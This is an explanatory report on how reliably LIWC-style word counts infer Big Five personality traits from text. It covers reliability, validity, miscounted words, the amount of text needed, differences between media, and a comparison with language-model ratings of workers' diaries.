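# Inferring Big Five personality from written text: the reliability of word-count markers for team members and for AI systems' stated dispositions

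## What personality tests and word counts are supposed to measure

Text-based personality assessment means inferring what people are like from what they write. In the simplest computerized version, a program counts how often a writer uses certain kinds of words, such as first-person pronouns or words about anger, and researchers or vendors interpret the counts as signs of personality traits. The best-known such program is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count).

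A manager who wants to know whether a colleague will be hard to work with might run the colleague's messages through a text profiler and get a low score for agreeableness. An evaluator judging whether a chatbot is fit for use might read its account of its own character, in which it seems careful and even-tempered, to predict how it will act once people rely on it. Both are using words to infer a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, and what they can conclude depends on how well each step of that inference holds.

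The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer users. Its stated dispositions are the tendencies it describes itself as having, for instance by answering a question about its character with "I double-check my work". That reply is generated like any other output, and only the model's behaviour can show whether it does double-check.

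### The five traits

Most research on text and personality uses the Big Five, a set of five broad traits. *On Text-based Personality Computing* (Fang, Giachanou and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 studies that predicted personality from text, and 45 of them used the Big Five. The list below pairs an everyday example of each trait with an item from the short questionnaire used in *Vital personality scores and healthy aging*.

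- Openness to experience is curiosity and readiness to take up new ideas. A colleague high in openness suggests a different way of running the weekly meeting. ("Original, comes up with new ideas")
- Conscientiousness is diligence and self-control. A conscientious colleague checks the figures again before sending the report. ("Works until a thing is done")
- Extraversion is sociability and energy in company. An extraverted colleague starts conversations with strangers at a conference dinner. ("Outgoing, likes people")
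- Agreeableness is consideration for others. An agreeable colleague takes over a shift for someone whose child is ill. ("Kind and considerate")
- Neuroticism is proneness to worry and low mood. A colleague high in neuroticism lies awake before a routine presentation. ("Gets nervous easily") Many researchers score this trait in the opposite direction and call it emotional stability.

Each trait is a continuous dimension, like height. "An introvert" is shorthand for someone who scores below the average of some comparison group on extraversion, and many people score near the middle. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a commercial test popular with employers, instead puts people into one of two categories on each of four scales, so two people who score just either side of a dividing line get opposite labels. Fang and colleagues recommend the Big Five partly because a continuous score keeps information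 that is lost when people are sorted into categories.

The five traits came from the words people use to describe one another. Researchers started from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people develop words for any personality difference that matters to them. They collected many English terms, such as *warm* and *curious*, asked people to rate how well each described them, and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Several independent research groups arrived at the same five dimensions. Later work with larger sets of adjectives, in English and other languages, suggested a sixth, honesty-humility, so the number five is a well-supported convention that could still change.

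Because of this origin, Fang and colleagues suspect that text may carry more signs of the Big Five than of the Myers-Briggs types. The origin alone supports that idea only slightly. English speakers have the word *warm*, which shows that they notice warmth in others, but not whether warm people use more pronouns than cold people do. Word counting depends on links like that between writers' traits and their own word choices.

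### Self-report and observer report

Nobody can observe a trait directly, so psychologists estimate it, usually from questionnaires. In a self-report, people answer questions about their own personalities. In an observer report, someone else rates them, such as a spouse, a friend, a colleague, or sometimes a stranger who has watched a short video.

Self-ratings and observers' ratings can both be wrong. People know their own thoughts and feelings, but they can misjudge themselves or adjust their answers to look good. Observers see only part of a person's behaviour. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled ratings of 44,178 people from 263 samples, and they explain observers' errors with a model by the psychologist David Funder. For an accurate rating, the person must show the trait when the observer is present, and the observer must notice the signs and interpret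 them correctly. Neuroticism often isn't visible to observers, since a colleague may never see the worrying. Agreeableness seems hard to interpret, since even people who know someone well differ over how agreeable that person is, perhaps because liking someone is partly a matter of taste. Knowing someone for a long time doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as parents agree with their children's self-ratings only about as well as friends do.

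Connelly and Ones found that observers' ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did, so self-report should not be the standard by default. A text score may measure something real even when it disagrees with the writer's self-report, and agreement between the two may mean that both reflect the writer's flattering self-image.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

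Researchers usually express agreement between two measures as a correlation, written *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means one measure predicts the other perfectly. The square of *r*, called the variance explained, is the share of the spread in one measure that the other accounts for.

Suppose that extraversion scores in a large company have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly how far a typical employee is from the average, and that some word count correlates .30 with these scores. The variance of the scores is 10 squared, or 100. The word count explains .30 squared, or 9 percent, of that variance, which leaves 91. The square root of 91 is about 9.5, so guesses based on the word count will typically miss an employee's score by about 9.5 points, compared with 10 points for guessing the company average every time. If the correlation were .60,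 the word count would explain 36 percent of the variance, and the typical miss would still be 8 points.

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated on the same person. One check is to give the same questionnaire twice. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reports correlations of about .67 to .85 between Big Five scores from two sittings several weeks apart, depending on the trait and the questionnaire. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* reports a range of .68 to .93 for sittings five weeks apart. Another check is internal consistency, which is high when people's answers to the items of a scale correlate with one another. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which ranged from .79 to .86 across the five traits in the first sample of *The Norwegian Adaptation of the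 Big Five Inventory-2* (Føllesdal and Soto, 2022).

Validity is how far a measure captures what its makers say it measures. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it correlates only weakly with measures of different traits. A text score that tracked extraversion well would still be a poor measure of it if it tracked openness equally well. Føllesdal and Soto tested both kinds of validity by giving 209 students two Big Five questionnaires five days apart. Scores for the same trait correlated .77 on average, and scores for different traits correlated .13, ignoring the sign. Criterion-related validity is how well a measure predicts a criterion, which is an independent measure such as job performance or recorded behaviour.

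A measure can be highly reliable and still invalid. A word-counting program is perfectly reliable in the narrow sense that it gives the same percentages every time it runs on the same message. A program that counted the letter *e* and labelled the result "conscientiousness" would be just as reliable, but not valid. Fang and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity by the kind of error that affects each. Random error, such as misreading a question on the second sitting, lowers reliability. Systematic error, such as a neuroticism scale containing an item unrelated to neuroticism, damages validity, and repeating the test will not reveal it.

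Low reliability limits validity. Under the usual assumption that random errors are unrelated to each other and to the traits, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a text score and a trait truly correlate .50, and the reliabilities are .50 for the text score and .80 for the questionnaire, the observed correlation will be about .32. Part of that drop comes from error in the questionnaire. Studies of text still commonly treat questionnaire scores as the correct answer, and none of the 60 studies that Fang and colleagues reviewed dealt with this error.

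### How well ordinary measures agree

A correlation of .30 between word use and a trait should be compared with what ordinary personality measures achieve, not with 1.00, which no personality measure reaches.

Two questionnaires for the same trait agree best. Novikov and colleagues report that correlations between different Big Five questionnaires usually range from .6 to .9. Føllesdal and Soto found a correlation of .77, and they report that the English versions of their two questionnaires correlated .92 when people filled them in together. Both figures are a little high as benchmarks because about a third of the items in the newer questionnaire are identical to items in the older one.

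Agreement between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them is much lower. The table gives the average correlations that Connelly and Ones found, adjusted to show the correlation expected with a single observer.

| Trait | Family member | Friend | Work colleague | Stranger | All observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .48 | .40 | .24 | .22 | .41 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .38 | .18 | .13 | .37 |
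| Openness | .43 | .37 | .20 | .12 | .34 |
| Emotional stability | .43 | .33 | .14 | .08 | .34 |
| Agreeableness | .37 | .29 | .23 | .09 | .29 |

The column for colleagues is the relevant one for the manager. A single colleague's ratings of a person share only 2 to 6 percent of their variance with that person's self-ratings. Much of the shortfall comes from individual raters' quirks, and combining several raters reduces it. Connelly and Ones calculate that if two observers' ratings typically correlate at .30, ten observers are needed for their average rating to have a reliability above .80. Føllesdal and Soto had about 4.5 colleagues rate each participant and modelled what those ratings had in common, which correlated with self-ratings at .47 on average. Participants also chose their own raters, which may have raised the correlation.

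Raters can agree with each other more than they are accurate, as ratings by strangers show. Two strangers who rate the same person's extraversion agree with each other at .40 on average, but one stranger agrees with the person's own rating at only .22. For emotional stability, the figures are .23 and .08. Strangers probably agree partly because they share stereotypes about faces or voices that have little to do with the person.

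Strangers agreed especially little about someone's personality when they had only written or electronic communication to judge from. Their agreement ranged from .09 for emotional stability to .23 for extraversion, compared with .29 to .50 when they could see and hear people behaving naturally. The figures for text come from only three or four samples, with about 240 people in all, and they concern human readers. A program might find signals that readers miss. Still, these results give no reason to expect personality to be obvious from a few messages.

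The last benchmark is the correlation between a trait and a single act. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel observed that trait scores from questionnaires persistently correlated between .20 and .30 with almost any other kind of measure, and he called this range the "personality coefficient". *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) recounts how a later author raised the upper limit to .40 and how critics took such numbers as proof that traits hardly matter. Funder disagrees, and has a good case, because some of the best-known demonstrations that situations shape behaviour have effects of about the same size, and when behaviour has many causes, each can explain only a limited share of it.

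Correlations with behavior in particular tasks are often within or below Mischel's range. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled studies of economic games, in which players can help others at a cost to themselves, and found correlations between personality traits and behavior in the games ranging from −.18 to .26. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites an average correlation of .10 between self-control questionnaires and laboratory tasks meant to measure related abilities. These correlations may be weak partly because the tasks often have low reliability.

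Single acts are hard to predict because people vary so much from one occasion to the next. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, notes that behaviour in one situation correlates no higher than about .3 to .4 with behaviour in another, so the most talkative guest at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative person in a seminar. Average behaviour is much more stable. When participants recorded their behaviour several times a day, their average for one week correlated about .9 with their average for another. Trait questionnaires also predict average behaviour better than single acts, and *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* puts the correlations found in earlier work at .18 to .56. A trait score describes someone's long-run tendency and carries much less information about what that person will do on a given occasion.

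The manager's inference has two steps, from score to trait and from trait to behaviour, and each step weakens it. Suppose the profiler's score correlates .30 with agreeableness, and agreeableness correlates .30 with losing patience with a client on a given day. If the score is linked to the behaviour only through the trait, the two correlate at .30 × .30, or .09, and the score accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in the behaviour. The messages might contain more direct evidence, such as rude replies to clients, but then the manager would learn more by reading them than by scoring them. The evaluator's inference has only one step, from self-description to behaviour. But all the correlations here come from studies of people, and it takes tests on language models to show whether a chatbot's self-description predicts its behaviour at all, and how it compares with a human self-report.

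## How a word-counting program turns writing into a trait score

Scoring a colleague's agreeableness from their messages takes two calculations. LIWC first calculates the percentage of words in the text that fall into each of its categories. The user then has to combine those percentages into a trait score.

### From text to percentages

The analyst first has to decide which words count as the person's own. An email thread contains earlier messages by other people, and a signature repeats the same words in every email. Mahmud, Zhou and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing The Selection of Strangers To Answer Questions in Social Media*, scored Twitter users' personalities from their posts but left out retweets because other people had written them. Two analysts who remove different text from the same mailbox will get different percentages.

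The program then looks up each word in its dictionary, a set of word lists with one list for each category, and adds one to the count of every category whose list contains the word. The manual for LIWC-22, the version released in 2022, gives the example of "cried", which adds one to each of ten categories, including sadness, verbs and words about the past.

Last, the program divides each count by the total number of words. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a speech of 1,000 words contains 50 positive-emotion words and 10 affiliation words, so it scores 5.0 percent and 1.0 percent. The percentages for a text don't add up to 100 because the categories overlap. Some categories are designed to contain others, so every anger word is also a negative-emotion word, and every negative-emotion word is also an emotion word.

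### How the dictionary came about

The LIWC-22 dictionary has more than 12,000 entries, including whole words, word stems, phrases and emoticons. Its developers started from candidate lists and had judges vote on whether each word suited its category. They then checked the lists against 15,000 texts to see how often people used each word and which words tended to occur together. A category is internally consistent if people who use one of its words also tend to use the others, and words that lowered this consistency became candidates for removal.

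The judges' votes are evidence that the words on the anger list are words for anger, but not that irritable people use them more often.

LIWC-22 also reports summary scores for analytical thinking, clout, authenticity and emotional tone, none of which is a Big Five trait. The program derives these scores from its other categories, but its makers have not published the calculation. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025), a review of studies that applied such tools to programmers' writing, describes these scores as the only part of LIWC that is not transparent.

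### From percentages to a trait

A Big Five score needs a formula, and the usual one is a weighted sum:

trait score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ, where zᵢ = (rᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here *r* is the percentage of the person's words that fall in a category, *m* is the average percentage in a comparison group, and *s* is the standard deviation in that group. Each *z* is therefore how many standard deviations the person's use of that category is above or below the group average. The weight *w* is positive if people who use the category more tend to score higher on the trait, and negative if they tend to score lower.

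Some systems skip the standardising step. Mahmud and colleagues multiplied the weights by the raw rates, which lets common categories dominate. Suppose writers typically differ by 1.5 percentage points in their use of "we" words but by only 0.5 points in anger words. If both categories have equal weights, ordinary differences in "we" words will affect the raw score three times as much.

The weights have to come from data on people whose traits researchers have already measured another way. Mahmud and colleagues took theirs from a 2010 study by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni. Yarkoni collected the blogs of 694 people, most of whom also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and correlated their trait scores with their use of 66 LIWC categories. Mahmud and colleagues used the statistically significant correlations as weights. For friendliness, one of the narrower traits within extraversion, words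 about friends have a weight of .23, "we" words .22, and words about causes −.13.

Correlations are convenient weights, but using them this way counts each category as separate evidence. For example, the word "hate" lowers an agreeableness score twice, once as an anger word and once as a negative-emotion word. Fitting all the weights together can correct for this, because each weight is then adjusted for the other categories. In 2007, Mairesse, Walker and colleagues trained models of this kind on essays by 2,479 psychology students, who had written whatever came into their heads for 20 minutes and filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The models used 88 LIWC categories and 14 other features, such as how concrete the words were. *Learning Complex Users' Preferences for Recommender Systems* (2021) defines a trait score as a weighted sum over all 88 categories, with weights obtained by the method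 Mairesse and colleagues had proposed.

The weights depend on the kind of writing used to derive them. Agreeableness correlated with anger words at −.23 in the blogs Yarkoni studied and −.16 in the student essays. Its correlation with words about the home was .19 in the blogs but only .04 in the essays. Neither sample included work messages, and the blogs averaged about 115,000 words each, far more than most managers will have from one colleague.

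A weighted sum has no natural scale, so a vendor needs a norm group, the population whose scores define high and low. Xu, Gou and colleagues (2017), in *Raising Awareness of Conveyed Personality In Social Media Traces*, built a prototype that converted each trait score into a percentile among 3 million social media users. A "low" score from such a system means low compared with people posting on social media, so an office worker might get one simply because work messages contain less about family and weekends.

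### A worked message

Take this invented message of 40 words, sent to a colleague by someone on a software team:

> We are now happy with the new layout. The client wrote, "I noticed the delay," so I will stop the old process tonight and restart the server. Can you send our test results to Priya before the call tomorrow morning?

The formula for agreeableness here uses only three categories to keep the arithmetic short. The norms and weights are invented, though the weights have the same signs and roughly the same sizes as Yarkoni's correlations.

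| Category | Words found | Rate | Invented average | Invented standard deviation | z | Invented weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words | We, our | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 2.0 | .20 | .40 |
| Positive emotion | happy | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 | .20 | .30 |
| Anger | none | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 | −1.0 | −.25 | .25 |

The contributions add up to .95. If the three rates are unrelated in the norm group, the scores have a standard deviation of about .38, so this writer is 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the writer is more agreeable than 99 percent of people.

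The words "we", "our" and "happy" are weak evidence for this score. About a quarter of it comes from the absence of anger words, but a person who uses anger words at exactly the average rate will still use none in about four out of five 40-word messages. LIWC's guidance is to treat any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words with some scepticism.

If "now happy" becomes "not happy", the writer is complaining about the layout, but the score is still .95. LIWC counts "not" in a separate category, which a longer formula could include, but neither LIWC nor the formula would connect "not" to the "happy" beside it.

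If the client's "I noticed the delay" becomes "I hate the delay", the anger rate rises to 2.5 percent, 4 standard deviations above average. The anger contribution falls from .25 to −1.00, which lowers the total to −.30. The writer drops from the 99th percentile to about the 21st because of a word the client wrote.

The same thing happens if "stop the old process" becomes "kill the old process". Programmers use "kill" to mean ending a running program, but Mairesse and colleagues list it, with "hate", among LIWC's examples of anger words. With both changes, the total is −1.55, lower than almost everyone's in the norm group, although the writer has expressed no anger.

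### How often the counts are wrong

Errors of this kind are common in real text. In *Choosing the Right Words*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) asked three judges to read 1,000 Facebook posts, each containing a word from the positive- or negative-emotion list of an older LIWC dictionary, and decide whether the word added to that emotion in its sentence. A majority said it did in 70 percent of cases. The judges were lenient, accepting the "happy" in "Happy New Year" as positive emotion.

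The researchers then looked for the cause of 100 of the errors. The most common cause, in 38 cases, was a word used in another sense, and plain negation caused 16. Word stems caused a few more. For example, an entry meant to match "numb" and "numbness" also matched "number", so a post thanking someone for a phone number counted as negative emotion.

LIWC's developers accept that the program is "relatively crude" but argue that such errors seldom matter in longer texts. Their example is "mad", which is on the anger list but can also express affection, as in "mad for her". A happy writer will probably use several positive words and few other anger words, so one mistaken match has little effect. This argument works for errors scattered at random, but a programmer who writes about killing processes every day will get too high an anger rate however many messages are counted. The extra text will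 also make that rate look more reliable than it is.

A word can predict a trait even if it doesn't mean what its category label suggests. Yarkoni's weights describe how the counts, including the miscounted words, correlated with bloggers' questionnaire scores. If bloggers often used "mad" affectionately, the weight for anger words already reflects that. But this holds only while people use the words as those bloggers did, and a software team, a hospital ward and a debt-collection office each have their own technical vocabulary.

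### The same diaries, counted and read

A language model can take account of a "not" or a quotation mark, so comparing its ratings with LIWC's percentages gives some idea of how much context matters. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, using spoken diaries from 279 Korean call-centre workers. For 15 days, the workers recorded three short entries a day about their mood and stress. The researchers transcribed the entries and combined each day's into one text, which averaged about 98 words.

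OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated each day's text on 13 features, from 0 for absent to 1 for dominant. LIWC-22 has no Korean dictionary, so the researchers had the same model translate the diaries into English and ran LIWC on the translation. They checked whether days that ranked high on a feature by one method also ranked high by the other. The table shows the rank correlations for nine features.

| Feature | Correlation between LIWC and GPT-5.2 |
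|---|---|
| References to other people | .79 |
| Work | .72 |
| Anger | .65 |
| Positive emotion | .63 |
| Sadness | .48 |
| Negative emotion | .38 |
| Self-focus | .28 |
| Time pressure | .15 |
| Anxiety | .08 |

Agreement was high for topics with their own vocabulary, since it is hard to talk about a customer or a shift without using a word for one. For anxiety, the two methods barely agreed. Even after averaging each person's scores over the 15 days, the correlation was −.02, compared with .82 for references to other people, so the shortness of the daily texts can't fully explain the disagreement.

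LIWC found at least one anxiety word in 81 percent of the daily texts, so a lack of words to count doesn't explain the poorer agreement for anxiety. It found an anger word in only 22 percent, and agreement for anger was still good. Jeong and colleagues suggest that Korean speakers tend to hedge anxiety or convey it through the situation they describe, and that translation loses some of this. Questions about stress may also have drawn worried-sounding words from nearly everybody, anxious or not. Translation probably affected the measure of self-focus as well. Korean speakers often leave out "I", but an English translation has to supply it, so LIWC was partly counting pronouns the translator had added.

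The two anxiety scores have a correlation of .08, so they are not interchangeable even though they share a label. The correlation does not show which score is wrong, because neither is an independent measure of the worker's anxiety. Even a high correlation would not show that the scores were accurate, since both methods could respond to the same misleading words.

The study used the workers' own daily stress ratings as the criterion. Background information such as age, depression and Big Five scores explained 13.2 percent of the variance in those ratings. Adding LIWC's percentages raised this to 16.9 percent, and adding the model's ratings instead raised it to 30.4 percent. Three clinicians who compared the two sets of scores without knowing which was which preferred the model's in 84 percent of their decisions.

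This is good evidence that counting missed much of what the workers said about their stress, but the comparison favoured the model in several ways. The model processed the original Korean, while LIWC processed only a translation. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different translator, LIWC's results shifted and the model's did not. The clinicians saw only the texts on which the two methods disagreed most, and they were among the study's authors. Stress on a given day is a passing state, so the results don't show which method better measures a lasting trait such as agreeableness.

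### Why people still count words

The strongest reason to count words is that anyone can check the result. A colleague who gets a low agreeableness score can ask which words produced it, find "kill" on the list, and show that it referred to a computer process. The prototype by Xu and colleagues made this easy by displaying the words in each post that had raised or lowered each trait score. A language model can give reasons for its rating, but they may not describe how it produced that rating.

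A word-counting program gives the same counts for the same text every time, even ten years later, as long as the dictionary stays the same. GPT-5.2 was nearly as consistent when Jeong and colleagues had it rate 200 texts five times each. The reliability of a single rating averaged .94, though it was .81 for self-focus. A company that uses a commercial model also depends on the provider to keep that version available. Once the user has the software, word counting costs almost nothing and runs on an ordinary laptop, without sending anyone's messages to an outside firm.

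The percentages have these advantages, but the trait score has them only if the vendor publishes the weights and the norm group. The advantages do not make either the percentages or the trait score valid. Hunter and Grant point out in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective* that nearly all direct evaluations of LIWC have come from its originators and supporters, mostly in the research settings for which they developed it. The Facebook study is one of the exceptions.

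## How stable the scores are across text length, time and medium

A manager who scores a colleague's messages needs a result that would still hold for the next hundred messages. That depends on how much the colleague's word use changes from one text to the next, from month to month, and between email and chat. LIWC's manuals concentrate instead on internal consistency, or whether texts that use some of the words in a category also tend to use the others.

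### Whether the words in a category go together

Cronbach's alpha treats each word on a list like a question on a questionnaire. For a category of *k* words:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' separate variances / variance of the category total)

A word's variance measures how much its percentage differs from text to text. If texts with a lot of "hate" also tend to have a lot of "angry", the variance of the category total is larger than the sum of the words' variances, and alpha rises towards 1. If the words are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is 0.

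The LIWC-22 manual reports alpha and a second coefficient, Kuder–Richardson formula 20 (KR-20), which is the same formula for items with only two possible values. To calculate it, the program records only whether each word appears in a text, not how often.

| Category | Alpha (percentages) | KR-20 (present or absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | .79 | .93 |
| First-person singular ("I", "my") | .49 | .85 |
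| Anger | .30 | .82 |
| Sadness | .25 | .80 |

The gap already appeared in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007*, where Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues listed .40 and .97 for function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of").

LIWC's developers argue that alpha understates reliability in language. People answer several questions about the same thing on a questionnaire, but in writing they usually make a point and move on. A writer who has used "furious" has less need to use "mad", which lowers alpha even though both words express anger. The words in a category also differ greatly in how common they are. The use of "I" varies far more than the use of "mine", and alpha tends to be too low when one item accounts for most of the variance.

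These are good reasons to distrust a low alpha, but they don't show that KR-20 is accurate. KR-20 is high when some texts contain many different words from the list and others contain few, which can happen just because some texts are longer. For example, if a list has 100 unrelated words, each making up one word in 10,000 of everyone's writing, a 500-word text will contain about 5 of them on average and a 2,000-word text about 18. In a collection with equal numbers of both, KR-20 for this meaningless list is .82, the same as LIWC-22's figure for anger. If all the texts had the same length, it would be about 0. Alpha would be about 0 in either collection, because it is calculated from percentages, which don't rise with text length alone.

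The texts behind the manual's figures differ in length, so KR-20 is probably too high, though the published coefficients don't show by how much. The texts also come from sources as different as tweets and novels. If one kind of writing contains more anger words of every sort, both coefficients go up, whether or not individual writers differ. LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench* sensibly recommends calculating internal consistency on the texts the analyst intends to score.

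Even then, the coefficient would not show whether people's scores stay the same over time. One colleague might always write "mad" and another always "furious". Each one's anger rate could stay the same for years, even though the two words never occur together. A third might send one email full of anger words and never use them again. To find out, researchers have to score the same people more than once.

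### Whether a writer gets a similar score later

The best-known evidence comes from a 1999 study by the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King. They used daily diaries by 15 inpatients in addiction treatment, daily class assignments by 35 students, and journal abstracts by 40 social psychologists. They treated each person's texts as the items, so a category's coefficient was high if people who used it a lot in one text also did so in their others. According to Lazarević, Bjekić and colleagues (2020), in *Ambulatory assessment of language use*, the average coefficient was .59 and more than half the categories exceeded .60, but Pennebaker and King did not report which categories had low coefficients.

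That .59 applies to all of a person's texts combined. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* texts as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where *r* is the reliability of a single text. With ten texts per person, for example, an overall reliability of .59 would correspond to only .13 for each text.

Lazarević and colleagues measured this directly by having 250 Serbian students write down whatever came to mind for ten minutes, on ten occasions over two months. They ran a Serbian version of LIWC on the texts, which averaged 244 words. The table gives the reliabilities they found for some categories, and the last column shows how many such texts would be needed for a reliability of .80, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

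| Category | One text | Ten texts | Texts needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing and informal words | .30 | .81 | 10 |
| "I" words | .24 | .76 | 13 |
| Positive emotion | .20 | .71 | 16 |
| "We" words | .13 | .60 | 28 |
| Sadness | .06 | .41 | 59 |
| Anger | .05 | .33 | 82 |
| Average of all categories | .16 | .60 | |

The average of .16 means that lasting differences between writers account for only about a sixth of the variation between single texts. For anger, the share is about a twentieth, and 82 texts of this length total about 20,000 words. The invented agreeableness formula for the software team's message used anger, "we" words and positive emotion, none of which is reliable in a single text.

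These figures also help to settle the argument over whether alpha understates stability. It can, since the ten-text reliability for "I" words is .76, well above LIWC-22's alpha of .49. But the reliabilities for anger and sadness, .33 and .41, are close to their alphas and about half their KR-20 values or less. The comparison is rough because the language and dictionary edition differ.

Low reliability limits validity. A category with a reliability of .16 can't be expected to correlate above .36 with a questionnaire whose reliability is .80, even if people's long-run use of those words correlates perfectly with the trait. With ten texts, the limit rises to about .69. A trait score that combines many categories can be more reliable than the individual categories because some of their errors cancel out.

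Everyday speech is less stable than these essays. Lazarević and colleagues also had 74 students wear a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every six minutes for three days. The recordings captured about 2,000 words per student, nearly as many as the ten essays, but the average reliability over the three days was only .28. Three of the essays reached .37 with about a third as many words as the recordings. The essays were probably steadier because the students did the same task each time, whereas the recordings took in lectures, meals and phone calls. The passage of time can't explain the difference, because the recordings covered consecutive days and the essays were five days apart.

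In *The sounds of social life*, Mehl and Pennebaker (2003) recorded 52 students for two days and again four weeks later, and concluded that everyday language was "highly consistent across time and context". That seems generous, since Lazarević and colleagues report that the study's correlations averaged .41 for grammatical categories and .24 for psychological ones, even with the categories that had proved too unreliable left out. They also cite a 2010 study of text messages by Yee and colleagues that found the opposite pattern, with .14 for grammatical categories and .35 for psychological ones. By comparison, retest correlations for Big Five questionnaires are about .67 to .85 over several weeks.

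### How much error comes from short texts

Some of this instability is pure chance, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose that a proportion *p* of everything a person writes belongs to some category, and that each word is an independent draw from that person's vocabulary. In *n* words, the expected number of hits is *np*, with a variance of np(1 − p). The rate is the number of hits divided by *n*, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n², which simplifies to p(1 − p)/n. The square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error:

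standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 0.5 percent of a colleague's words are anger words, 1,000 words of their email should contain about five, and the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.22 percentage points. Counts of three or seven would be unremarkable, so the same person could score 0.3 percent one month and 0.7 percent the next without having become angrier.

| Words of text | Standard error for a 0.5% category | Standard error for a 5% category |
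|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 points | 2.18 points |
| 1,000 | 0.22 points | 0.69 points |
| 5,000 | 0.10 points | 0.31 points |
| 20,000 | 0.05 points | 0.15 points |

Halving the error takes four times as much text. The error is also proportionally larger for rare categories. At 1,000 words, it is 45 percent of the rate for the rare category and 14 percent for the common one. This partly explains why anger and sadness were less stable than "I" words in the Serbian essays, though some uncommon categories, such as words about the body, were fairly stable there.

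Mehl, Robbins and Holleran (2012), in *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic*, collected essays from 90 students that averaged 766 words. Positive-emotion words made up 2.9 percent of the text on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points between students. The formula gives a chance error of about 0.6 points, which would account for about 45 percent of the variance between students.

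The true error is larger because words come in clusters. A colleague in dispute with a supplier may use six anger words in one email and none for the next month. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of words in each message and ρ measures how alike words from the same message are in whether they belong to the category. With messages of 100 words and an invented ρ of .03, the variance is about four times as large. The standard error for the anger words doubles to about 0.44 points, and the 1,000 words are only as informative as 250 independent ones. For the same total number of words, a few long emails give a less precise score than many short ones because they cover fewer occasions.

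### How much text is enough

In *On the Stability of Online Language Features* (2015), Haber, a researcher at IBM, measured the combined effect of chance and clustering on the scores in real text. Haber converted LIWC counts into Big Five scores with a model Yarkoni had built from blogs. The texts were Twitter posts, posts on one large company's internal blogs, forums and wikis, and emails by employees of the energy company Enron. For people who had written at least 15,000 words, Haber compared scores from smaller samples with the score from the larger body of text, expressing each as a population percentile.

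The average deviation fell below 10 percentiles once samples reached about 4,000 to 5,000 words. Two people picked at random differ by 33 percentiles on average, so a sample of this size carries information about how a person usually writes. But 10 percentiles is an average, and Haber found that being 95 percent confident of a small deviation requires much more text. For a given number of words, email scores varied most and Twitter scores least, probably because emails are longer, so the same number of words comes from fewer messages.

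Haber also found that scores from consecutive tweets differed more from the person's overall score than scores from randomly picked tweets. Messages written close together resemble one another, so 5,000 words from one difficult week represent a colleague less well than 5,000 words spread over a year. If messages average 40 words, as in the software team example, 4,000 to 5,000 words is 100 to 125 messages, after removing quoted text and signatures.

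These deviations somewhat understate the error because the smaller sample is part of the 15,000-word text that Haber compared it with, and that text is itself only a sample of what someone writes. If words were independent, a 5,000-word sample that was off by 10 percentiles on this measure would be off by about 12 from a score based on unlimited text. Haber's test also measures reliability, not validity.

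### What changes with the medium

More text doesn't help if the norms come from a different kind of text. Haber compared average word use in different media among people who had each written at least 5,000 words. Even among one company's blogs, forums and wikis, 10 of LIWC's 68 categories differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If a category follows a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 puts the average writer in one medium at the 79th or 21st percentile of the other. Some of the gaps are easy to explain, such as the scarcity of pronouns in wikis. It is harder to see why words such as "should" and "would", which LIWC calls discrepancy words, were nearly twice as common in the forums as in the blogs.

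When Haber compared Twitter, email and the company's text, 54 of the 68 categories differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Profanity was 70 times as common on Twitter as in the business writing, and words about religion were 19 times as common. Words about jobs were 40% as common on Twitter, and "we" words were 72% as common.

Gaps like these distort a trait score when its norms come from another medium. Compared with Twitter users, an ordinary office worker says "we" often and hardly ever swears, and a typical formula would turn both into a higher score for agreeableness. In Haber's calculations, an openness score that was high for Twitter would have been near the bottom of the range for wikis, and the reverse was true for extraversion. A colleague who moves from email to chat could therefore get a different personality profile even though their personality hasn't changed.

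Haber recommends calculating separate norms for each medium, and any vendor should do at least that. But too few people had written enough in several media for Haber to compare the same writers across them, so some of the differences may come from who uses each medium. If outgoing employees prefer forums, separate norms would hide a real difference by giving forums and wikis the same average extraversion. Norms for email in general also ignore topic. An employee who answers complaints all day has more reason to write "angry" and "sorry" than one who announces new products, so a fair comparison needs people who do similar work.

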